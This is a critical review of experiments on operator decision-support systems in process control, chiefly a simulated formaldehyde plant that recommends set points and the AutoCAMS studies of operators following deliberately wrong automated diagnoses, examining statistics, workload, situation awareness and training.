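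Two more groups would have separated the effects. One would get only the early warning, such as "nitrogen flow low", without a diagnosis or a value. The other would get the full recommendation, but only after the alarm sounded. If the first group were as fast as the advised group, a plant could get most of the benefit from a better alarm, which is much easier to build than an influence diagram with three learning agents.

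### Were the entries more accurate?

Accuracy improved significantly only when the nitrogen supply failed (p = 0.001). The differences in the tank and reactor upsets could easily be chance (p = 0.20 and 0.63, respectively). Amazu and colleagues conclude from the one clear result that the system helps operators make more precise decisions.

The scores for the three upsets are based on different kinds of data. For the supply failure, Amazu and colleagues used the pump power that the participant entered. For the tank upset, they used the actual nitrogen flow, which should match the entered value once the valve is in manual. For the reactor upset, they used a temperature in the heat recovery section. *Experiment data* lists this variable as the temperature at the inlet of a heat exchanger, and separately lists the cooling value that the operator sets by hand. If those labels are right, the reactor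 score measures the state of the plant rather than what participants entered, so it can't show whether the recommendations improved their entries.

Another problem is that Amazu and colleagues filled six missing accuracy values with zero, which is a perfect score on this measure. A person who never touched the pump could therefore score better than everyone who did. The researchers do not report which groups or upsets the six values belonged to.

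The zeros probably don't account for the whole result. In the worst case, all six belonged to advised participants in the supply failure, and the other 15 advised participants were no more accurate than the comparison group. The six would then rank above everyone else, but a typical p-value would still be about 0.11. The zeros could, however, make a modest improvement look large. The data are public, so anyone could settle this by repeating the test without the missing cases.

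Even a real gain would only mean closer agreement with the written range, which the comparison group also had on its screen but had to find first. Without average scores in plain units, such as kilowatts of pump power, it is also hard to tell whether the improvement made a practical difference to the tank.

### What happened to the plant

The first of the experiment's two outcome measures ranks the consequences from 1 to 5, where 1 is a safe plant, 2 is traces of air in the tank, 3 is air in the tank, 4 is a shutdown, and 5 is an implosion or an overheated reactor. Air is dangerous because it can form a flammable mixture with the methanol vapour. A small drop in pressure can change the rank, since the tank counts as contaminated below 0.98 atmospheres and as shut down at 0.97.

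The second measure is success or failure. At the tank, participants succeeded if, by the end of the session, the pressure was normal or rising and the plant had not shut down. At the reactor, they failed if the highest temperature alarm went off.

On the first measure, the advised group did better when the nitrogen supply failed (p = 0.004), but the groups did not differ significantly in the other two upsets. On the second measure, Amazu and colleagues found no significant difference in any of the three upsets (p = 1 for both upsets at the tank and p = 0.18 for the reactor upset).

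These results are compatible. A person who starts the backup late may let some air into the tank and still restore the pressure before the session ends, which counts as a worse consequence but not as a failure. Acting faster would keep the air out without changing whether that person fails. The success rate in the tank upset could also hardly improve, since almost everyone saved the tank with or without recommendations.

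Abbas and colleagues found that the consequences were nearly the same in the two groups, but they averaged each person's results over all three upsets, which could easily hide a gain in one of them.

Amazu and colleagues also fitted two statistical models to the results of all four groups and used them to estimate the probability of success. One is a Bayesian network, the other a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of factors into a probability. In the tank upset both put every group between 94% and 99%. For the harder upsets they give these estimates:

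| Upset | Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen supply | Bayesian network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Nitrogen supply | Logistic regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Reactor | Bayesian network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
| Reactor | Logistic regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

For the supply failure, recommendations add at most a few percentage points in all the models. In a group of 21, a rise from 86% to 91% is a difference of one person.

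The two analyses give different results for the reactor upset. In the Bayesian network, people did best with alarm priorities and paper procedures, and recommendations made performance slightly worse. In the regression, every additional kind of support helped. But the regression fits a single coefficient to the group numbers, treating 1 to 4 as amounts of support, so it can hardly show one kind of support helping and the next one hurting. The steady rise in its estimates is therefore weak evidence that every addition helped. The Bayesian network doesn't have this restriction, but with about 20 people per group, its estimates are imprecise too.

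Surprisingly, reaction time did not help the models predict who would fail, even though it was the measure on which recommendations made the largest difference. The algorithm that prepared the data for the Bayesian network found no cut-off in reaction time that improved the prediction, and the stepwise regression also dropped it. The number of alarms and the type of upset predicted failure best, but the number of alarms is partly a result of failing, because a plant that is getting out of control sets off more of them.

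Speed can still matter, because three minutes could decide the outcome in a plant with a shorter margin. At this tank, even slow participants had enough time, and at the reactor, switching to manual early did not solve the problem. But a study that reports only faster reactions does not show that operators save the plant more often.

### The reactor upset

In the reactor upset, the only significant difference Amazu and colleagues found was that people with recommendations acknowledged more alarms than the comparison group (p = 0.018). The advised group may have kept a better overview of the alarm flood, or they may only have clicked more.

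For this upset, Amazu and colleagues report survival time, which they define as the time of the last activity before the temperature spikes. The goal was to last the full 1,080 seconds, so a longer time is better. The group with recommendations lasted 680 seconds on average, and the comparison group lasted 788. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report the same figures as response times, which makes the shorter time look like an advantage, and conclude that the group with recommendations performed better overall.

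Other results support reading the time as survival, meaning how long people kept the reactor under control. In this upset, group 2, which had alarm priorities, had a significantly longer time than group 1, which had none, and also failed significantly less often. That would be odd if the time measured how slowly people reacted. Amazu and colleagues nevertheless treat the longer time as a drawback when they discuss the two groups, which contradicts their own definition.

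The advised group may therefore have lost control about 108 seconds earlier. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.08 in one paper and 0.06 in the other), although a summary table in the 2025 paper marks it as significant. A rough 95% interval runs from 241 seconds earlier to 25 seconds later. The data do not prove that recommendations did harm in the alarm flood, but they give even less support for a benefit.

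There are several possible reasons. In their preprint, Abbas and colleagues observe that recovering the plant and following the constantly changing values precisely became difficult during the alarm flood. People also lost time if they tried the first recommendation, which could not work in this upset. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the task's complexity made people within each group behave very differently from one another, which would hide a moderate effect.

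Alarm priorities, a much simpler form of support, had a clearer effect in the flood. Group 2 failed significantly less often than group 1 (p = 0.034), although its entries were less accurate by the experiment's measure. Moving the procedures from paper to the screen made no significant difference to failures. A plant that has not yet prioritized its alarms would probably gain more from doing that first, at least for upsets like this one.

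### Many tests and a contradictory result

Testing more differences makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. Amazu and colleagues ran 34 tests to compare the advised group with the comparison group, and 62 more to compare the other neighbouring groups. Neither they nor Mietkiewicz and colleagues mention correcting for this.

If recommendations had no effect at all, about two of the 34 tests would still be expected to fall below 0.05. In fact 15 did, so chance can't explain the whole pattern. It could explain some of the weaker results. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests:

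0.05 / 34 ≈ 0.0015

The shorter reaction and recovery times at the tank and the shorter response time when the nitrogen supply failed pass this threshold easily. The advised group's lower numbers of alarms and opened procedures in the tank upset also pass. The gain in accuracy just about passes (p = 0.001). The milder consequences in the supply failure (p = 0.004) and the larger number of acknowledged alarms at the reactor do not pass. If all 96 tests count, the threshold drops to about 0.0005 and the gain in accuracy fails too.

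This correction is strict, particularly when the measures are related. Someone who reacts early will usually also recover early and see fewer alarms, so these are not really separate tests. A result that fails the correction may still be true, but a second experiment is needed to confirm it. The gains in speed at the tank don't depend on how strict the correction is.

The papers also appear to contradict each other about overall performance. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found that it was better with recommendations in the first two upsets, as did Amazu and colleagues. The preprint by Abbas and colleagues describes overall performance as greater in the group without recommendations, but its discussion section and the journal version both state the opposite.

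The most likely explanation is a reversed scale. The rating depends mainly on how quickly people recovered from the alarm, and the preprint reports shorter recovery times with recommendations, so the group that had them is very unlikely to have had the worse rating. But if "optimal" was coded as 1 and "poor" as 3, the group with the higher number did worse, and a reader of the graph could easily think it did better. The preprint's sentence is therefore not good evidence that recommendations lowered performance.

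A different problem affects the averages in both versions. To combine the upsets, Abbas and colleagues rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Abbas and colleagues then averaged the three results for each person. This works when a low value is good in every upset, which is probably not true of response time. At the tank, a value near 1 means the person was among the slowest to respond, but at the reactor it means the person kept the temperature under control almost to the end. If Abbas and colleagues used the same log data for the reactor upset as Amazu and colleagues, the lower average response time they report for the advised group combines a real improvement at the tank with possibly worse temperature control at the reactor.

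### An earlier experiment with nuclear procedures

Hsieh and colleagues (2012) tested their system for finding the right procedure in a nuclear power plant. The 32 participants were graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators, and they had to pass a qualification test after training. According to the summary by Abbas and colleagues, the system reduced errors and decision time by 25% each and raised decision accuracy by 18%. Participants also reported lower mental workload and preferred working with the system.

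In this experiment, unlike the one at the formaldehyde plant, people made fewer errors as well as faster decisions. But the tasks were different. Participants here had to pick the right procedure from many, which is what the system helps with. In the formaldehyde experiment, an error meant losing control of the plant, which depends on much more than the diagnosis. Mietkiewicz and colleagues add that the nuclear system filtered out irrelevant information and prioritized critical alarms. Some of its benefit may have come from better alarms, the same support that reduced failures in the reactor upset.

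The percentages are also hard to interpret without the underlying error rates. A 25% reduction could mean 30 errors instead of 40 in 100 decisions, or three instead of four. If every decision was either right or wrong and both figures are relative changes, they are consistent only if people were wrong about 42% of the time without the system and about 31% with it.

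## Does advice lower workload, and do operators still understand the plant?

In the formaldehyde experiment, people who received recommendations felt less frustrated, but their overall workload was not clearly lower. They rated their own awareness about the same as the comparison group did, yet they scored lower when the researchers questioned them during the upsets. The lower scores may reflect a real loss of understanding, but the researchers asked the two groups partly different questions at different moments.

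### Workload ratings

In the study by Mietkiewicz and colleagues, the overall NASA-TLX workload score did not differ significantly between the groups with and without recommendations (p = 0.59). Of its six ratings, only frustration was significantly lower with recommendations (p = 0.04). The other five, including mental demand (p = 0.38) and effort (p = 0.85), did not differ significantly. These results are weaker than the study's conclusion that the system noticeably reduces workload.

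One p-value of 0.04 among seven comparisons is not surprising. If the recommendations had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 30%. The ratings are related, so the actual probability is somewhat lower, but 0.04 is still well above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05 / 7, or about 0.007.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues also ran a rank test, which gave a p-value of 0.02 for frustration. This is probably not stronger evidence, because the rank tests were likely one-sided. All 17 of their rank tests on the workload and SART ratings gave p-values below 0.5, while 12 of the 17 ordinary t-tests on the same ratings gave values above 0.5. A one-sided test counts only differences in one direction, which roughly halves the p-value, so the two-sided value for frustration would be about 0.04 again.

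The suggestion box could still plausibly lower frustration, because it spares people a search through the procedures while the pressure is falling. But they may have to think just as hard.

The experiment also can't rule out a real reduction in workload. A reduction of half a standard deviation would be worth having in a control room, but with 23 people in the comparison group and 25 in the advised group, it would reach statistical significance in only about four out of ten such experiments.

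Abbas and colleagues found that recommendations lowered workload scores on average across the three upsets, but the advised group's score rose during the alarm flood at the reactor. They had rescaled the scores separately for each upset, so the rise can't simply mean that everyone found the reactor harder. It suggests that the advised group's advantage shrank or disappeared when operators had the most to do.

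### Heart rate and skin conductance

The participants wore a smartwatch that recorded heart rate, skin temperature and skin conductance, which increases with sweating. In their 2024 analysis, Mietkiewicz and colleagues had usable data from 14 people without recommendations and 17 with them. The advised group had a lower heart rate, which they interpreted as a sign of less stress, but the result was borderline (p = 0.05 in one test and 0.09 in another). Skin temperature and conductance did not differ significantly between the groups.

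The researchers used raw pulse readings, which they acknowledged as a limitation. One healthy student may have a resting pulse of 60 beats per minute and another 80, so with groups this small, a few people with a slow pulse can produce a difference between the groups that has nothing to do with the task.

In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data with 41 participants, 20 without recommendations and 21 with them. This time they used analysis of covariance to compare the groups after adjusting for each person's baseline. The difference in heart rate was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.148).

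The paper nevertheless prints "adjusted" average heart rates that are 7 to 9 beats a minute lower in the advised group. These can't be right if the rest of the analysis is correct. Given the variation in the published table, an adjusted gap that large would have been overwhelmingly significant, but the reported test result corresponds to a gap of only about 1.6 beats. Skin temperature has the same mismatch, with printed averages about 0.8 °C apart but a test result that corresponds to a gap of about 0.05 °C. The printed figures are probably unadjusted averages. If so, most of the gap in heart rate already existed at baseline.

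Heart rate differed significantly between the upsets, which the authors attribute to complexity. But in both groups, the reported average was highest during the first and easiest upset, so people may have been nervous at the start.

Each skin conductance value is a person's average during an upset divided by their average during the breaks, so 1 means no change.

| Upset | Without recommendations | With recommendations | p |
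|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 1.4 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Nitrogen supply | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| Reactor | 1.1 | 1.35 | 0.38 |

None of these differences is significant. The direction of the difference changes at the reactor, as it may have for the workload ratings, but the figures are too noisy to support a conclusion.

Abbas and colleagues averaged over the upsets and found that the advised group had higher skin conductance and temperature but a lower pulse. Higher conductance usually suggests more arousal, whereas a lower pulse usually suggests less. They attribute this combination to reduced activity of the parasympathetic nervous system. But that system slows the heart, so reduced activity should raise the pulse, and chance is a simpler explanation for the results.

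### What a smaller pupil can show

Pupil diameter was the only measure that differed significantly between the groups in the 2025 reanalysis. The advised group had smaller pupils while the critical alarm was active (p = 0.003), and the difference would remain significant after a correction for the four measures in the paper. Mietkiewicz and colleagues call it strong evidence of lower cognitive load.

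Pupils widen when people think hard, but they also widen with excitement, and they respond far more to light than to thought. For the advised group, a suggestion box filled the lower right quarter of the support display; the comparison group did not have the box. Heat maps that Abbas and colleagues made from the eye-tracking glasses show that the advised group looked mainly at the box instead of the procedures. If the box was brighter than the rest of the display, looking at it would shrink the pupils without any change in effort. Adjusting for a baseline removes differences between people and in room lighting, but not a change that begins when someone turns to the box.

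The baseline is a bigger problem. For the pupil measurements, it ran from the start of the session to the first critical alarm. The fault began after 60 seconds, and the system warned people before the alarm, so the advised group's baseline could include reading the advice, switching to manual and entering a value. The comparison group did most of this work after the alarm. The analysis may therefore compare people who were past the hardest part with people who were in the middle of it. If so, the recommendations moved the effort earlier, which is useful but not the same as reducing it.

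Measuring participants' pupils during the alarm period may also have excluded some of the best performances, because some participants corrected the fault before any alarm sounded and so had no alarm period.

The statistical models also wrongly treat repeated measurements of one student as measurements of different students, because they include terms for the group, the upset and the baseline but none for the person. Judging by the degrees of freedom in the published tables, there were 93 measurements for heart rate and 91 for the pupils, from at most 41 people. For heart rate, 93 is exactly three for each of the 31 people in the 2024 analysis.

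This makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because someone whose pupils are unusually small in one upset will probably have small pupils in the next. The usual correction divides the test statistic F by

1 + (3 − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the measurements of one person that remains after the adjustment. Suppose that about 30 people supplied the pupil data. With no remaining correlation, the p-value stays at 0.003. With a correlation of 0.5, it rises to about 0.04, and above roughly 0.6 the result is no longer significant. If the measurements came from all 41 people, with fewer from each, the result would narrowly survive even a perfect correlation. A model with a term for the person would settle the matter. For heart rate, the correction would only make a non-significant result weaker.

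The effect is also smaller than the difference between the printed averages, which is 0.2 to 0.3 millimetres. The adjusted difference, calculated as for heart rate, is only about 0.1 millimetres, or 3% of the diameter.

Even if the difference in pupil size is real, it could mean more than one thing. Abbas and colleagues suggest that the advised group may have found the task "less demanding or engaging", but lower engagement is less welcome in a control room than lower demand. They treat smaller pupils in this paper as a benefit of the advice. In another paper, they found that people in the advised group who strayed further from the recommended values had smaller pupils, which they interpreted as reduced arousal.

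### Self-ratings and spoken answers

The groups did not differ significantly on any of the ten items of SART, a questionnaire in which people rate their own situation awareness. People who received recommendations didn't rate the situation as significantly less complex (p = 0.75) or the quality of their information as significantly higher (p = 0.37), although the system had given them a diagnosis and a recommended value.

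The advised group, however, scored significantly lower on SPAM, the spoken questions during the upset, both overall and at two of the three stages. The table combines the p-values from Mietkiewicz and colleagues with shortened versions of the questions that Amazu and colleagues list.

| Stage | Comparison group | Advised group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Which alarm needs checking first, and why? | What is the decision support system about? | below 0.005 |
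| Planning | Why did this alarm go off, and what will you do? | What was the suggestion, and was it clear what to do and why? | 0.14 |
| Intervention | What will change in the plant now, and why? | The same question | below 0.005 |

SART and SPAM can disagree because they measure different aspects of situation awareness. SART records how people feel about the upset afterwards, when they have usually seen how it turned out. Someone who entered 5.6 and watched the pressure recover may remember the situation as clear, even if they couldn't have explained a few minutes earlier why the pressure was falling. SART also includes how much attention the person had to spare, which SPAM doesn't measure.

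The lower monitoring score means little, since the groups answered different questions. For the intervention score, though, everyone had to predict how the plant would respond to what they had just done, and the advised group did worse. This is the best evidence in the experiment that recommendations somewhat reduce people's understanding of the plant. An operator who enters a recommended flow without knowing what it should do to the pressure will be slow to notice if the change doesn't work.

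But the timing may have differed even for this question. The comparison group usually got the last question in about the twelfth minute, while the researchers questioned the advised group right after specific actions, according to Amazu and colleagues. Someone in the comparison group might therefore have watched the pressure recover for several minutes before answering that it would, whereas someone in the advised group who had just moved the valve had to predict what the pressure would do before seeing it.

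The researchers also scored the answers themselves, knowing which operators had the recommendation system. A scorer who expects advice to make people passive could unintentionally underrate a short answer. Independent scorers who didn't know the groups could have prevented this for the last question, because its wording doesn't reveal the group.

The papers also give conflicting accounts of the overall result. In the abstract of their journal article, Abbas and colleagues list increased situation awareness among the results, but in the results section they describe awareness as "effectively lower" in the advised group. In the preprint, they report lower awareness in the discussion and higher awareness in the conclusion. They cite SART and the eye-tracking data in the conclusion, but their chart shows the advised group lower on both SART and SPAM.

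The formula for SART may be one source of confusion. Both versions print it as demand minus supply of attention, without the rating for understanding. With that formula, a low score would be good, because it would mean people had attention to spare. The printed formula is probably a misprint of the usual one. Either way, the SPAM results point to lower scores with advice, and the data do not clearly support the claim in the abstract.

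### Why did people who followed the advice score higher?

Within the advised group, SPAM scores were higher among people who kept their settings closer to the recommended values, acknowledged more suggestions, or found the advice easier to understand. This pattern seems odd if advice lowers awareness.

Both findings can be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the comparison group averages 4 out of 5. In the advised group, the half who follow the advice closely average 3.5 and the other half average 2.5. The advised group then averages 3, below the comparison group, even though the people who followed the advice closely did better than those who didn't.

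The finding within the group is the less certain of the two. Abbas and colleagues kept correlations above 0.4, and in a group of 25 a correlation of 0.4 is only just significant on its own. They examined many pairs of measures, and they do not mention this one among the correlations that remained significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that over-reliance explains the lower SPAM scores. But people who followed the advice more closely tended to understand the plant better, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they had been copying values without thinking. A weaker form of over-reliance could still fit this result. Having the advice could make everyone think a little less about the plant, while the most careful people both read the advice properly and follow it well. However, a low SPAM score can't establish over-reliance without a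 test in which some of the advice is wrong.

The wording of the questions is a simpler explanation. Amazu and colleagues observed that many people in the advised group relied on the screen-based procedures instead of the suggestions, and that several did not notice a suggestion immediately. Someone who ignored the box and worked out the fault from the mimic might understand the tank very well but have little to say about the suggestion. That person would stray from the recommended values and score poorly on SPAM, while someone who had just followed the suggestion could easily repeat it. The wording could therefore lower the advised group's average and raise the scores of those who followed the advice. It can't explain the lower intervention score, though, because that question was the same for everyone.

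People with recommendations also had less need to search for the cause. They opened fewer mimics, and the short procedure in the suggestion box left out the troubleshooting steps. A person who has to find out why the pressure is falling reads the nitrogen flow, checks the controller and rules out other faults, and learns about the plant along the way. Mietkiewicz and colleagues similarly note that traditional procedures take longer but tend to give people a better understanding of the situation. Doing less of this diagnostic work could explain a poorer answer to the last question, since it is easier to predict an action's effect after working out why it is necessary.

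Skipping the search is not necessarily over-reliance, because the system exists to take over the diagnosis. If it is nearly always right, an operator may reasonably give up some detail to save three minutes. The loss becomes dangerous when the diagnosis is wrong or the system fails. The experiment does not cleanly test this explanation either, because the researchers asked only the comparison group the question that would test it best, which was why the alarm went off.

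Confusion may also have played a part. Amazu and colleagues saw people try to follow the suggestions and the written procedures at the same time, and sometimes perceive a conflict between them. Some then stopped using the suggestions. Confused people would both depart from the recommended values and struggle to say what would happen next, which could produce the correlation even if following the advice had no benefit. It is also possible that people who understood the plant well followed the advice because they could more easily see that it was sensible.

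Abbas and colleagues looked more closely at three pairs of people from the advised group. In each pair, the person who paid attention to the recommended value as well as the suggested steps had better situation awareness than the other, who relied on the steps alone, the screen-based procedures, or a mixture of both. The researchers conclude that following the recommended values improves awareness but raises workload. The pairs are weak evidence for the higher workload, because only one of the three people who followed the values closely had a higher workload than their partner, although the other two did rate the system itself as an extra burden. The researchers also chose these six people for their different habits, so the pairs illustrate ways of working but can't show what is typical.

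The eye-tracking data fit several of these explanations. The advised group looked at each point for longer and made smaller, slower eye movements, which might mean they had stopped scanning the plant or might mean they already knew where to look. *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms* summarises an experiment by Bhavsar and colleagues in which people handled disturbances in a simulated process. While correcting a disturbance, those who succeeded concentrated on the relevant variables and moved their gaze less between parts of the display than those who failed. Successful and unsuccessful participants looked around about equally during normal operation. A narrow gaze during an upset is therefore poor evidence of low awareness, unless the operator is looking at the wrong thing.

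### Workload and awareness in other experiments

Few other process-control experiments have compared people with and without advice on these measures. In the nuclear experiment by Hsieh and colleagues (2012), participants reported lower mental workload when software helped them find the right procedure. The software took over a search through many procedures. In the formaldehyde experiment, the comparison group already had on-screen procedures and coloured alarms, and the suggestion box gave the advised group one more thing to read. These differences could explain why workload fell clearly only in the nuclear experiment.

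Kang and Lee (2022) also report a lower workload with their system for the first phase of a nuclear emergency. Much of their evidence is the 95% cut in the number of tasks, which is an imperfect measure of workload because the few tasks that remain may be the most difficult.

Neither experiment measured situation awareness, as Mietkiewicz and colleagues point out. A system that made operators faster and more relaxed while they lost track of the plant would have looked successful in both.

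Recommendations may do less harm to awareness than closed-loop control. According to Endsley and Kaber (1999), cited by Amazu and colleagues, intermediate levels of automation help keep operators from falling "out of the loop", or losing track of what the process is doing. An operator who has to enter the value at least knows that it has changed. The formaldehyde experiment had no group with closed-loop control, so it can't show how much understanding operators keep by entering the value themselves.

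## What happens when the recommendation is wrong?

The formaldehyde experiment can't show how often people accept a wrong set point, because Abbas and colleagues treated the recommended values as optimal and didn't deliberately include wrong ones. Two pieces of advice turned out to be wrong, but neither is a good test of whether people follow wrong advice. The system corrected its first diagnosis of the nitrogen supply failure after about ten seconds, and switching to manual at the reactor was sensible to try even without advice.

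Better evidence comes from AutoCAMS, a microworld (a simplified simulated plant) that a newcomer can learn in hours. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology gave students an aid that diagnosed faults correctly for a while and then got one wrong. Between 20% and 74% of the students who had never seen the aid make such a mistake followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with about 5% of those who had.

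### A fault that people could diagnose alone

AutoCAMS simulates a spacecraft's life-support system, which keeps oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their target ranges until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. A master alarm then comes on, and the operator has to find the cause and order the right repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator controls the affected subsystem by hand. If the operator ordered the wrong repair, the alarm stays red and the operator has to keep controlling the subsystem by hand until a correct repair is complete.

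The operator also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute. Checking a diagnosis therefore takes time away from other work, as it would in a control room.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, randomly assigned 56 engineering students to four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid throughout. The other three had an aid in the middle three of five 40-minute blocks:

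- In the first of these groups, the aid only named the fault.
- In the second, it also listed the necessary actions, which the students then carried out. This version is the closest to a system that recommends set points.
- In the third, it carried out the actions itself once the student had confirmed the diagnosis.

The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and the 19th wrongly. The researchers had told the students that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair. Even so, 18 of the 42 students with an aid (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially difficult. If 7% of the aided students would have got it wrong anyway, the wrong advice accounts for about 36 of the 43 percentage points.

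Before that, the aid had clearly helped. Students who had it got almost every diagnosis right, compared with 91% in the group without it.

Two features of the task affect how far the 43% applies elsewhere. A wrong repair order meant at most some extra minutes of manual control for the students, so they risked little by accepting the diagnosis as a first guess. People might check more carefully if a mistake could destroy a tank. On the other hand, the readings in AutoCAMS always unambiguously contradicted the wrong diagnosis, whereas a wrong set point can be much harder to spot. If the system recommends 4.2 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour when the tank needs 5.6, no single reading on the screen shows that 4.2 is too low.

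### Is it riskier to recommend an action than to name the fault?

In groups of 14 students, the wrong diagnosis misled six whose aid only named the fault, seven whose aid also listed the actions to take, and five whose aid carried out those actions itself. Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference, but the groups were too small to rule out a real one. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the last two groups runs from 50 percentage points fewer students misled with the aid that acted by itself to 22 points more.

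Two earlier experiments, as summarised in later work, found that an aid's errors did more harm when it recommended a response. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One identified where the ice was, and the other also recommended a response. Both aids improved decisions when they were right. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the drop was larger with the aid that recommended a response. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar result in a simulated command and control task, where wrong advice did the most damage to decisions if the aid had recommended one specific option as the best. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) state the general concern that the risk of adverse effects rises with the amount of support an automated system provides.

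A recommended set point is about as specific as advice can be, so the experiments with pilots and commanders suggest that it carries some extra risk when it is wrong, compared with a message that only names the fault, such as "control valve failure". But the pilots and commanders faced very different decisions from those at a chemical plant, and the extra risk did not appear in AutoCAMS, the more similar task.

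### Did people check?

In AutoCAMS the readings stay hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each then remains visible for ten seconds. This lets researchers record exactly what a person looked at. Manzey and colleagues worked out in advance which checks would confirm each diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings and the medium ones three or four. The hardest required two readings and two interventions, such as changing a control and watching the effect. The score for checking was

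checking score = necessary checks completed / necessary checks

While the aid was right, students completed an average of 93.5% of the necessary checks, and this did not fall significantly over the three blocks. They opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, which looks more like efficiency than carelessness. They completed 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. On the hardest faults, students whose aid carried out the repair checked significantly less than the others. Most of them still opened the readings but skipped the interventions.

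Incomplete checks explain only some of the errors. Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, seven had left out at least one necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong but still ordered the wrong repair.

Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because something didn't fit, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual. This suggests that the students who missed it kept checking the readings but no longer took in what they meant, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing".

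Timing alone can't prove this, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 other engineering students. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had looked at and what the readings had been. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not checked everything. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, although it was much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway, and that student could not give a clear reason.

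Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked. This supports the explanation, but the students answered after they had made their decision. Someone who read the low flow correctly, dismissed it and accepted the diagnosis might later remember a normal flow because the diagnosis implied one. With only four such cases, the experiment can't separate poor attention from a memory that changed to fit the decision.

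If operators skip checks, a system could require them to open the nitrogen flow display before they accept a value. That would not help someone who opens the display but doesn't take in the number. A supervisor who reviewed the clicks of those 11 students in the first experiment would have rated their checking as perfect. Asking the operator to type in the current flow might work better, although the AutoCAMS researchers did not test this.

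### Training with deliberate failures

In the first experiment, 43% of the students followed the aid despite a warning that it could fail. Several AutoCAMS experiments tested whether seeing a failure works better than being warned about one.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), analysed data from 23 engineering students, all of whom had heard that the aid might fail. During training, the aid failed to report two of the ten faults for about half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest. Students in the first group recorded every fault they noticed and got feedback from the experimenter after each session, so they knew what the aid had missed.

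The test presented 14 faults. The aid gave no alarm for the 10th and 13th, and it misdiagnosed the 14th. The experiment therefore covered both kinds of over-reliance: assuming that no alarm means no fault, and accepting a wrong diagnosis.

When the aid missed the 10th fault, 8 of the 10 students who had only heard the warning failed to notice the fault before a reading was far out of range, compared with 2 of the 11 who had experienced missed faults in training. The experiment was small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). The students who had experienced missed faults had also looked at more readings while everything seemed normal, clicking about 19 times a minute compared with 14 for the other group.

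By the 13th fault, the gap between the groups had nearly closed, with 22% of one and 18% of the other missing it. The students without the special training had just experienced an undetected fault themselves, and that one real failure improved their detection, which the warning had not done.

None of this helped with the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed it, in roughly equal shares from both groups, although the aid had already failed to report two faults for everyone. Students who followed it had opened 49% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, compared with 89% for those who rejected it. These figures include readings that are useful but not essential, so they aren't comparable with the 93.5% in the later experiment. Most of the errors here came from incomplete checking, as only about a fifth of those who followed the diagnosis had looked at everything they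 needed.

The students apparently learned that the alarm could fail, but they did not become more suspicious of the diagnosis. The reverse also seems to have happened in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006), which Bahner and colleagues summarise. The aid gave wrong diagnoses during training, and the students then checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the process more closely while the aid reported no fault. If the same applies to control rooms, operators would need practice with both wrong set points and faults that the system doesn't report.

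The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues is the strongest test of training with wrong diagnoses. Half of the 88 students saw the aid misdiagnose the first fault of the session. All 88 then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one that the researchers were studying. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already reported on the same students in *Misuse of automation* (2010), so the two papers count as one experiment. In that paper, they also report that students had to pass a 45-minute test before taking part, and that the researchers told everyone to expect five blocks so that no one could guess when the session would end.

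The table compares the groups that worked with an aid. The first row comes from Bahner and colleagues, and the others come from the two experiments by Manzey and colleagues.

| What the aid had done earlier in the test | Students | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 11 correct diagnoses, two missed faults | 23 | 74% |
| 18 correct diagnoses | 42 | 43% |
| 5 or 20 correct diagnoses | 44 | 20% |
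| One wrong diagnosis, then 5 or 20 correct ones | 44 | 5% |

Students in the last two rows had the same training, aid and final fault, so the drop from 20% to 5% is a fair estimate of the effect of one earlier error. The estimate is uncertain because it rests on nine students against two. The published test gives a p-value of about 0.02, but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives 0.05.

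The differences between the first three rows are harder to explain. Fewer students followed the wrong diagnosis in the second 2012 experiment, which may be because training was longest there, but the experiments also used different versions of the aid. So no single rate from AutoCAMS is a good prediction for another system.

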